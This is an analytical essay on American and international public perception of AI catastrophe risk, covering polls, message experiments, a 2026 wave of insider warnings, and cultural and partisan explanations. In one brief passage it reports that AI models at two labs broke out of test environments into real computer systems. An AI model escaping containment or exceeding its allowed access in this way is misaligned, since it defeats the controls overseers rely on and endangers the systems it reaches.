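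Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether dramatic stories about AI distract people from harms that are already happening, and found that the stories do not. Their experiments are also the clearest evidence that headlines raise alarm about AI catastrophe, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. However, the experiments found a rise in concern, which can go up without any change in the probability that people would give to a catastrophe.

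Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Fifteen times, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

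This method can only rank messages against each other. A participant who would rate the jobs message 9 out of 10, the children message 9 and the extinction message 8 will keep picking extinction as the least compelling, even though it impressed her. The test also did not measure whether anyone's estimate had changed. The same participant might now think extinction more likely and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs.

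Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers with no link to their own lives. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement by researchers and executives, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. News of individual deaths evidently prompted more searches than a warning about human extinction, as the availability heuristic would predict.

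A longer and more personal warning seemed to have a larger effect. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions for about 50 more, first from a moderator who raised counterarguments and then from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

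That 20-point jump exaggerates the change. The median of 89 people is the answer of the 45th in order, and it leaps a whole range as soon as that person's answer crosses a boundary. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and six went down. Most of the movement came from people who knew little about the subject:

| How much they had heard or read before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
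|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Newcomers may have changed their answers most because they had the most to learn, or because they did not know the replies to Soares's arguments. The ten self-described experts may have been better at spotting weak points, but only two of them changed their answers, which is too few to support a conclusion.

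The audience was also unlike the general public, since its members had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Some of that gap may exist because the audience, unlike the researchers, was told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 40 answered only the first survey. If people who were unconvinced by the talk were more likely to skip the second, the rise looks bigger than it was.

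The study had no control group either. Some answers would have gone up or down if people had simply answered the same question twice in one evening, and some may have risen because people felt awkward doubting the speaker right after hearing him, even in an anonymous poll. A second audience, recruited the same way but sent to a lecture on another subject, would have shown how much of the six points was due to Soares. Soares also wrote up the results, with one co-author.

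### September 2026

Insiders had been warning about AI for years before September 2026. A safety-minded employee had already left Anthropic in February (Euronews, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence (The Washington Times, 2026).

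On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Fortune dates the post to the Monday. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Within a day, two researchers who were staying at Anthropic had backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

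The heads of the companies followed on Saturday 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

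This looks very much like the sequence that Kasperson and colleagues described. Coxon's post was the event, his former colleagues and the press passed it on, and the executives' statements were ripples that became news in turn. Lichtenberg (2026) asks in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. The content of a warning does not seem to decide how far it travels, since the letter with 1,300 signatures spread less than Coxon's thread. Timing probably helped, because the summer's break-ins had given people something concrete to imagine, and so did public support from people still at his former workplace.

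Polling began immediately. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13 to 15 September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

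| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
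| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

Politico and The Argument asked different questions, so the gap between the 27% in The Argument's June poll and Politico's 37% or 63% doesn't show that the warnings raised the share expecting extinction. Quinnipiac's polls don't show that concern fell, for the same reason. In March, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned "about AI", a question that covered every possible worry, including jobs. In September, after the loudest warnings yet, 73% were concerned, but that question covered only human survival.

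Quinnipiac did ask one of these questions in both months. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release with the same title, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, against 53% in September. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was about as precise, the margin for the difference between them is

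3.3 × √2 ≈ 4.7 points

The true change was therefore probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, so a large jump in general pessimism about AI's effect on daily life is very unlikely.

Answers to the same question had shifted much more in a quieter period, when the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the rise came from people making up their minds. Over those months the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Slow changes like these seem to have done more than the September warnings to worsen people's views of AI in everyday life.

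None of this shows what happened to fear of extinction, because Quinnipiac did not report a question about human survival in March. A person could have been convinced by Coxon's posts that AI might kill everyone and still think that it does her more good than harm for now. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best long-term comparison. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). AI progressed rapidly over those three years and there were several waves of warnings, so the rise cannot be attributed to what happened in September.

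### When a warning is evidence

Raising one's estimate after hearing Coxon is not obviously a mistake. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony, and Coxon has spent three years inside two AI companies and seen things that outsiders have not. That experience is a reason to take the warning seriously, even if its tone is alarming.

How much to worry depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, states this in odds:

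new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thinks a resignation like Coxon's is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. Her new odds are 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. But large companies always have some frightened employees. If 5,000 people work on AI and only 1% of them think a catastrophe is likely, those fifty people could produce several resignations a year whether or not they are right. Ruth hears about the one who left but not about those who stayed. A resignation is then about equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, so her estimate should stay near 5%.

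Now suppose that three more experts agree with him. If each had reached the same view separately, Ruth could double her odds four times, to 16:19, or about 46%. If all four had read the same papers and talked to each other for years, their agreement would add little evidence to the first warning, and her answer should be close to 9.5%. Hearing the same warning from fifty friends should add nothing. A cascade can mislead someone who reasons quite well, like Ruth, because she cannot easily find out which warnings are independent and so counts one piece of evidence several times.

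Some warnings carry more weight than others for the same reason. Musk had been warning about AI for over a decade, so he would probably have issued another warning whether or not it was true. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. On 10 September Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Something probably caused him to change his mind, so his warning carries more weight than Musk's.

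Anthropic and OpenAI also had a possible financial motive for their warnings. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company can profit from a reputation for building something terrifyingly powerful. Politico's poll found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings about human extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. There is no reason to doubt Hubinger's statement that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, but their sincerity doesn't show that they are right.

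For many people, the news was that AI researchers hold such views at all. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions discovered that researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Those researchers had been publishing their numbers for years, and in September 2025 Amodei had put the chance of catastrophic consequences, including severe job disruption and dangerous misuse, at 25%. Someone who first learned this from Coxon had good reason to change her estimate, much more than someone who already knew it. The Harvard audience fit this pattern somewhat, since newcomers moved most, but newcomers are also more easily swayed by the mood around them.

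### Learning or contagion

Researchers could tell learning from fright by checking how long a change in estimates lasts. A person who has learned something should keep her new estimate until she learns something else, while fright wears off. The Harvard survey ended with the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still said 70% in April. Neither result would be conclusive, since social pressure can sustain an opinion for years and people can forget good evidence. But if an estimate returned to its old level within weeks and nothing reassuring had happened, learning would be a poor explanation.

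If people learn from warnings, their response should also depend on who is speaking. An experimenter could give everyone the same 200-word warning and vary only who signed it, such as an AI safety researcher, a chief executive, a well-known actor or an engineer who doesn't work on AI. People who are learning should change their estimates most for the safety researcher and hardly at all for the actor, while people who are catching a feeling would respond to the words, whoever signed them. In message tests by Engagious (2026), citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Both groups were judging the same three men, so the difference came from the audience, though it could still reflect reasonable differences in trust. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

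The change should also be limited to the risk in question. Coxon wrote nothing that bears on floods or asteroids, so someone who thinks a deadly asteroid is more likely after reading him is responding to a mood, like the readers of sad stories in Johnson and Tversky's experiments. Pandemics are a worse comparison, because people could use AI to create one. Quinnipiac's question about daily life is a rough version of this check. The answers stayed flat, which counts against a general gloom about AI, but they would also have stayed flat if the warnings had no effect.

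Asking about asteroids and floods would require a new survey, but pollsters can check how long the alarm lasts by repeating questions they already have. Quinnipiac could ask Americans its question about human survival again in the spring of 2027, in the same words, and compare the result with the earlier 73%. If the figure fell steeply without any good news about AI, or rose after another viral resignation that told people nothing new, that would suggest much of September's concern was fright.

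## Who expects catastrophe, and does political mood change the answer?

The public already disagreed about AI before the warnings of September 2026. Comparing groups within one poll avoids most of the problem of question wording and gives a rough test for bias. An AI that killed everyone would kill women and men, Democrats and Republicans alike, so groups with the same evidence should give similar chances of extinction. Ordinary worry can reasonably differ between groups, since a young illustrator, for example, has more to lose from image generators than a retired plumber does.

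Most polls measure general worry about AI, and the people who report the most of it are not always the most worried about extinction.

### Ordinary worry

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). That share had hardly changed since 2023, but among adults under 30 it rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, the first time it passed half. In 2023 people over 64 were 19 points more likely than the under-30s to be mainly concerned, and by 2026 the gap was 4 points. Worries about jobs probably explain part of the change, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

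Women worry more than men, though the size of the gap varies. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found an 18-point gap in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found a gap of only 6 points in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. The largest gap by AI use is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July.

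| Groups compared | Survey | Answer | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 65% and 47% |
| Women and men | Eom and colleagues | Very or extremely risky for society | 51% and 45% |
| High school or less, and four-year degree | Eom and colleagues | Very or extremely risky for society | 48% and 48% |
| Aged 18–29 and 65 or over | Pew | More concerned than excited | 55% and 59% |
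| Aged 18–34 and 65 or over | AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | 41% and 73% |
| Aged 18–25 and 65 or over | Eom and colleagues | Very or extremely risky for society | 57% and 44% |
| Aged 18–29 and 65 or over | Annenberg | AI will have a negative impact on the US | 47% and 30% |
| Did not use AI in the past month, and heavy users | Annenberg | AI will have a negative impact on the US | 54% and 29% |

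The surveys give conflicting results on whether the old or the young are more worried, probably in part because their questions differed. Pew and the AI Policy Institute made people weigh concern against excitement, and only 4% of Pew's over-64s were mainly excited. Someone with no enthusiasm for AI may choose "concerned" even if her concern is mild. The other two questions let older people take a middle position, and many did. These differences don't explain why the age gap was 32 points in one of the polls on excitement and concern and 4 in the other. But the AI Policy Institute's figure for voters under 35 comes from 215 people, so it could be off by 6 or 7 points through chance alone. Young people who join paid web panels and expect to vote may also be unusual.

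The gap by use is also hard to interpret, because people may come to like AI by using it, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Use could explain some of the difference between the sexes too. YouGov found that men were more likely than women to have used AI for many purposes, such as coding (19% against 7%) and drafting or proofreading (31% against 20%).

Even together, these characteristics predict very little about how concerned an individual is about AI. In *Study Report*, a technical account of the Clearer Thinking survey on 16 concerns about AI, Travis M. tried to predict the average concern of each of 403 Americans from twelve characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, politics, religiosity and knowledge of AI. A regression, which weights the characteristics to give the best prediction, explained 8% of the variance.

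Using all twelve characteristics to guess each person's level of concern would make the typical error only about 4% smaller than guessing the average for everyone, because √(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96. Some of the 8% of variance explained is also due to chance. With 403 people, twelve columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 3% of the variance (12 ÷ 402), so the real share is probably nearer 5%.

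Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference, and both effects were modest. Being religious made no detectable difference, though that measure does not account for what each religion teaches about the end of the world.

People's views of AI are fairly stable, but the usual demographic categories leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The Annenberg survey interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. This suggests that people do not answer such questions more or less at random.

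### Worry about extinction

Heavy users of AI were much less gloomy than non-users in the Annenberg survey. But in a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

Both results could be right. Someone who uses AI every day can see that it is both useful and powerful, so she may expect it to be good for the country and still worry that a later version could be dangerous. But young people use AI more, and in YouGov's 2025 poll they were more likely to select AI as a cause of extinction, so age may explain some of the 2023 gap. Frequent users in 2023 were also early adopters, who had probably read more about AI than the average user has now.

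The sex gap of 6 to 18 points and the lack of an education gap both come from questions about general worry, and may not hold for questions about extinction.

Questions about survival also cover more than one fear. When a Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in September 2026 which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been picturing a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. Assessing that risk requires different evidence from assessing the risk that an AI system escapes control.

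### Where the parties differ

For a long time, researchers found little partisan difference in American views of AI. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, according to a YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties two years later. Since then, the parties have diverged on some questions about AI but not on others.

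| Date | Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | WIOD, reporting YouGov | AI could threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% |
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% |
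| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Congress should make sure the risk of losing control gets addressed | 87% | 82% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The March figures come from a YouGov survey about technology in general, and the September figures from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The second poll ran from 18 to 21 September, within two weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

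The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and its figures on safeguards support this. 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute has an interest in showing that regulation appeals to both parties, and its statements invited agreement. For example, the one about control combined a claim that the risk is serious with a demand that Congress act, so voters who accepted only one couldn't indicate that. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a similarly small gap, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

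The parties mostly agree on what ought to happen, but they differ more when a question concerns the current government or how serious the danger is.

Some of the difference in worry is really a difference between the sexes. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), women made up 64% of the Democrats in the June poll and 47% of the Republicans. If women in both parties were equally worried, and men likewise, the parties would still differ by

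(0.64 − 0.47) × (65 − 47) ≈ 3 points

The observed gap was 9 points, so the larger share of women among Democrats could account for about a third of it.

In the YouGov figures from the previous section, concern about AI ending humanity rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives. Rutgers instead measured confidence that AI would act in the public interest. From late 2024 to August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. It barely changed over the whole population, so the national average of 46% does not show these partisan shifts.

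### Losing the White House

A change of president might affect how worried people are about AI. Republicans and Democrats have repeatedly swapped views of the economy when the presidency changed parties, with supporters of the losing party becoming pessimistic almost at once. If the same mood affects views of AI, Democrats should have become more worried after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and Republicans less worried.

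The Rutgers figures fit this well, since the parties moved by 12 and 11 points in opposite directions. At first sight, the YouGov figures do not fit, because conservatives should have become less worried but did not.

The theory survives if something else raised everyone's worry over the same period. Suppose that conservatives start at 35%, that liberals are always 7 points more worried than conservatives, that being out of power adds 10 points to either side, and that three years of AI news added 9 points to both. The results would be:

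- Conservatives in 2023, out of power: 35 + 10 = 45%
- Liberals in 2023, in power: 35 + 7 = 42%
- Conservatives in 2026, in power: 35 + 9 = 44%
- Liberals in 2026, out of power: 35 + 7 + 10 + 9 = 61%

These figures match YouGov's exactly, but that is no evidence for the theory, because four adjustable quantities can nearly always be made to reproduce four numbers. Testing the theory would require more polling, such as repeating YouGov's question after the presidency next changes parties. If the theory is right, conservatives should then become about 10 points more worried than events alone would make them.

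If gloom is the explanation, it should also raise worry about threats other than AI. The March 2026 question hints at this, because Democrats were 9 points more concerned about "a technology" ending humanity even though the question did not single out AI. A rise in Democrats' worry about asteroids would be stronger evidence.

People can reasonably change their estimates of AI catastrophe when the government changes, because the risk depends partly on how well governments respond. A Democrat who thinks the Trump administration regulates AI badly has a reason to raise her estimate, and a Republican who trusts it has a reason to lower his. Both may be judging the administration carelessly, but neither is simply letting a bad mood affect the estimate.

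### Following the leaders

Party leaders may also influence what their supporters think. Most voters have little time to study AI, so adopting the views of people they trust is a sensible shortcut. President Trump's dismissal of the September warnings, for example, could have kept Republicans' worry down while Democrats' worry rose.

Republican voters have not followed him very far on policy, though. His administration has pushed to stop states from regulating AI, but only 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted that. Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle it better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

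Opinion about AI does not seem to follow ideology elsewhere either. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive, whatever their politics.

Leaders could still influence how serious the danger feels without changing anyone's views on policy. The 24-point gap in YouGov's September poll is compatible with that, but there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with. Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another poll. They could run the signed-warning test from the previous section with a Democratic and a Republican leader as the signatories, and see whether estimates of extinction risk changed with the signer's party.

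### Values, and the people who fear least

Both of those explanations concern events of the past few years. An older line of thought holds that people's fears follow from the kind of society they want. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to worry about partly in order to defend a way of life. Their cultural theory distinguishes ways of life by how much rank and rules constrain people and how closely people belong to a group:

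- Hierarchists accept rank and belong to close groups. They trust the authorities to manage technology, and fear disorder.
- Egalitarians belong to close groups but reject rank. They suspect powerful companies, and fear the technologies those companies control.
- Individualists reject both. They treat risk as opportunity, and fear restrictions on trade and enterprise.
- Fatalists live under other people's rules without belonging to a group. They see little point in worrying about what they can't control.

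The theory predicts that egalitarians will be alarmed by a few rich companies building something as powerful as AI, and that individualists will welcome it. Its prediction for hierarchists is less clear, because they might trust either the experts who build AI or the equally distinguished experts who warn against it.

The Clearer Thinking survey found weak evidence of the pattern. People who were more conservative worried less about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about AI being biased against some groups (−0.16), the two dangers on the list that an egalitarian would care about most. But politics explained only about 5% and 3% of the differences between people on those two issues, and it had no notable link with worry about the other fourteen dangers, which included superintelligence and handing control to AI systems.

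The main criticism of cultural theory is that it finds only small effects like these. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the theory's questionnaires typically explained only 5 to 10% of the variance in perceived risk. Other researchers have found that most people do not fit neatly into one of its four types.

A much larger study also found that people's values did little to predict their view of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They divided 40,960 respondents into eleven groups by their answers to other questions, on matters such as religion, family, immigration and trust. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists. But differences between groups accounted for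 only 0.70% of the variance, so nearly all the disagreement was between people with similar values.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed a more psychological version of the theory, which he called cultural cognition. In his account, people protect their standing among those who share their values, so they accept evidence that fits the group's view and look for faults in evidence that does not. He and his colleagues measured values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian.

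Their 2009 study of nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, is the closest precedent for AI. Few of its roughly 1,800 American participants knew much about the subject. Those who received no information about it had similar views whatever their values. Among those who read balanced information, hierarchical individualists saw more benefit and egalitarian communitarians saw more risk. On this account, opinion about a new technology becomes politically divided only as people learn about it.

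YouGov's figures seem to fit that sequence, with liberals and conservatives close together in 2023 and 17 points apart in 2026. But the timing fits poorly, because most Americans had already heard a good deal about AI by October 2025, when Eom and colleagues found a party gap of less than 2 points. Values also change slowly, so they could explain a sudden split only if AI had come to stand for something new, such as an alliance between the president and technology billionaires.

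The psychologist Sander van der Linden has argued that Kahan's cultural cognition scales largely measure political ideology under another name, so using them to explain political disagreement is nearly circular. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have pointed out that people who start with different beliefs will read the same evidence differently even if they care only about the truth. Someone who has always found companies trustworthy will give more weight to a reassuring safety report than someone who has not, even if neither is protecting an identity. Experiments that vary only the information cannot distinguish the effect of prior beliefs from that of protecting an identity.

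The best-known result in this field is the white male effect. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men consistently rated hazards as less risky than white women or non-white men and women did. Most of the effect came from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. They tended to be better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than everyone else. Kahan and his colleagues later linked the effect to hierarchical and individualist values, which tie some men's status to industries that other people call dangerous.

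Inequality, rather than values, may explain the gap. Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid found in 2011 that Swedish men and women saw risks similarly, while people of foreign background in Sweden saw more risk than natives did. They suggested that inequality matters more than sex or race as such. People who have little control over a factory and get little of its profit have good reason to see it as riskier than people who have more. The same reasoning applies to AI in hiring or policing, but much less to extinction, which would kill everyone.

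Views of AI risk only partly fit the white male effect. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* sorted 5,255 respondents to an August 2024 Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. Men's odds of being in the least worried group, which contained 11% of the sample, were about twice women's. Black respondents' odds of being in the most alarmed group, which contained 29%, were 40% higher than white respondents'. Both results match the older research. But Hispanic respondents' odds of being in the least worried group were 64% higher than white respondents', the opposite of what the white male effect predicts. The analysis treated sex and race separately, so it cannot show whether white men in particular stood out.

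### Trust

The evidence is mixed on whether worry about AI is mostly a lack of trust. The 1994 study suggests it might be, because the white men who were calm about risk also trusted the authorities.

Eom and colleagues measured how much authority people give to science, meaning how far they trust it as a source of knowledge and want scientists involved in public decisions. People who gave it high authority were about twice as likely as those who gave it low authority to expect AI to be very beneficial for society (37% against 18%). Their views of the risk hardly differed, with 53% of the low group, 44% of the middle group and 48% of the high group seeing a high risk.

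Trust in government is no better a predictor. In the World Values Survey data, people who had more confidence in their government than their compatriots did were in some cases slightly less favourable to AI, after allowing for their other answers, while people with more confidence in social media were more favourable. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may like AI because they trust institutions to control it, and others because they distrust institutions and think a machine might be fairer. If a poll includes both groups, their answers cancel out and trust appears not to matter.

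### Does gloom about everything make people gloomy about AI?

In two surveys, people worried more about AI's effects on society than on themselves, the kind of gap that van der Bles and colleagues treat as a mark of collective discontent. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Americans saw a high risk from AI for society and 24% saw one for themselves. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and the reverse was true of only 2.4%. General gloom about society would produce this gap, but many of the dangers people have in mind, such as deepfakes in elections, are in fact social.

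A better test is to ask the same people about AI and about something unrelated. *Latent Profiles* comes closest, because it uses Pew's 2024 survey, which also included questions about driving. The people most alarmed about AI rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse problems in their communities than the least worried people did. On a three-point scale where 1 meant a major problem, the most alarmed group averaged 1.35 for aggressive driving and the least worried group 1.55. The most alarmed group was also more likely to think that people were driving less safely than before.

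AI has little to do with drunk drivers, so this looks like a wider pessimism, and *Latent Profiles* interprets it as support for cultural theory. But the differences are small, and pessimism did not rise steadily with alarm about AI. The second most worried group, by far the largest, scored 1.20 for phone use at the wheel, almost the same as the most alarmed group's 1.19. Some respondents may also prefer the strongest answer to any question. The study also did not measure whether respondents felt the country was going wrong, which is different from seeing bad driving in their own town.

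The timing of the rise in worry about AI counts against a simple link with the national mood. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, a long-running measure of how Americans feel about the economy, fell from about 67 in November 2021 to about 60 in December 2022, while the share of Americans in Pew's surveys who were mainly concerned about AI went from 37% to 38%. By summer 2023 the index had recovered to about 70, and the share mainly concerned about AI had jumped to 52%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much more plausible cause of that jump than the economy.

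Two intervals are a small sample, and consumer sentiment is only one part of cultural mood. Still, if general gloom were the main cause of worry about AI, we would not expect the largest recorded rise in worry to come while consumer sentiment was improving.

More recently, mood may have mattered through anger. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If Lerner and Keltner are right about anger, an angrier public would not necessarily expect a catastrophe.

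Flanders and Nungsari trained a computer model to predict people's opinions of AI from their other answers in the World Values Survey, then tested it on new people. By far the best predictor of a good opinion was a general belief that science and technology make the world better. Given one person who thought AI good for humanity and one who thought it bad, the model identified which was which 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, the figure fell only to 75%, because many other answers carry some of the same information.

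This broad optimism, which people bring to AI from elsewhere, is a kind of mood, but it might also reflect knowledge. Someone who has seen vaccines and electricity improve lives has some reason to expect good things from the next technology, though past technologies are weak evidence about one that could act on its own.

### What national differences can show

The figures do not support using science optimism to explain national differences, even though it varies between countries as well as between people. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their general values, then looked at opinions of AI.

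| Countries | Think AI good for humanity, among those with an opinion | Had an opinion, leaving aside "don't know" and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Bolivia, Ivory Coast, Colombia, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 87.0% |
| Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 94.2% |

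The first group had the lowest average belief in the benefits of science and the highest opinion of AI. Within those four countries, the data showed no sign that people who were more optimistic about science were more favourable to AI. In the third group, each one-standard-deviation increase in science optimism was associated with a rise of about 14 percentage points in the chance of thinking AI good. The pattern among individuals in Sweden or Japan therefore doesn't explain why Indonesia and Sweden differ.

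Part of the first group's enthusiasm comes from who answered. The rest of the people in the last column said that they had never heard of AI. Counting them as not favourable gives roughly

0.825 × 65.7 ≈ 54% for the first group and 0.942 × 61.0 ≈ 57% for the third

and the order reverses. It would be odd to treat people who have never heard of AI as opposed to it, and nobody knows what they would think if they had. But the ranking depends on that choice. Morocco and Singapore also recorded no one at all who had not heard of AI, which probably reflects how the interviewers asked or coded the question.

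Other national comparisons have similar weaknesses. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found the most support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States and the least in India and South Africa, though even the least preferred policies scored above the midpoint of the scale. They recruited respondents online and matched each country's sample to its population by age, sex and education, but Indians who answer online surveys may still differ from other Indians in ways the matching misses. People in some countries also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and "artificial intelligence" may sound more or less alarming in translation.

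National differences can still be informative when they are large and the same people answer several questions. Chinese respondents, for instance, were the only ones who did not clearly prefer safety over innovation when choosing between regulatory proposals, and they preferred national to international rules. These choices make it less likely that they simply agree with whatever a survey puts to them, and suggest that they see a different purpose for AI, perhaps because it plays a larger part in China's hopes for growth.

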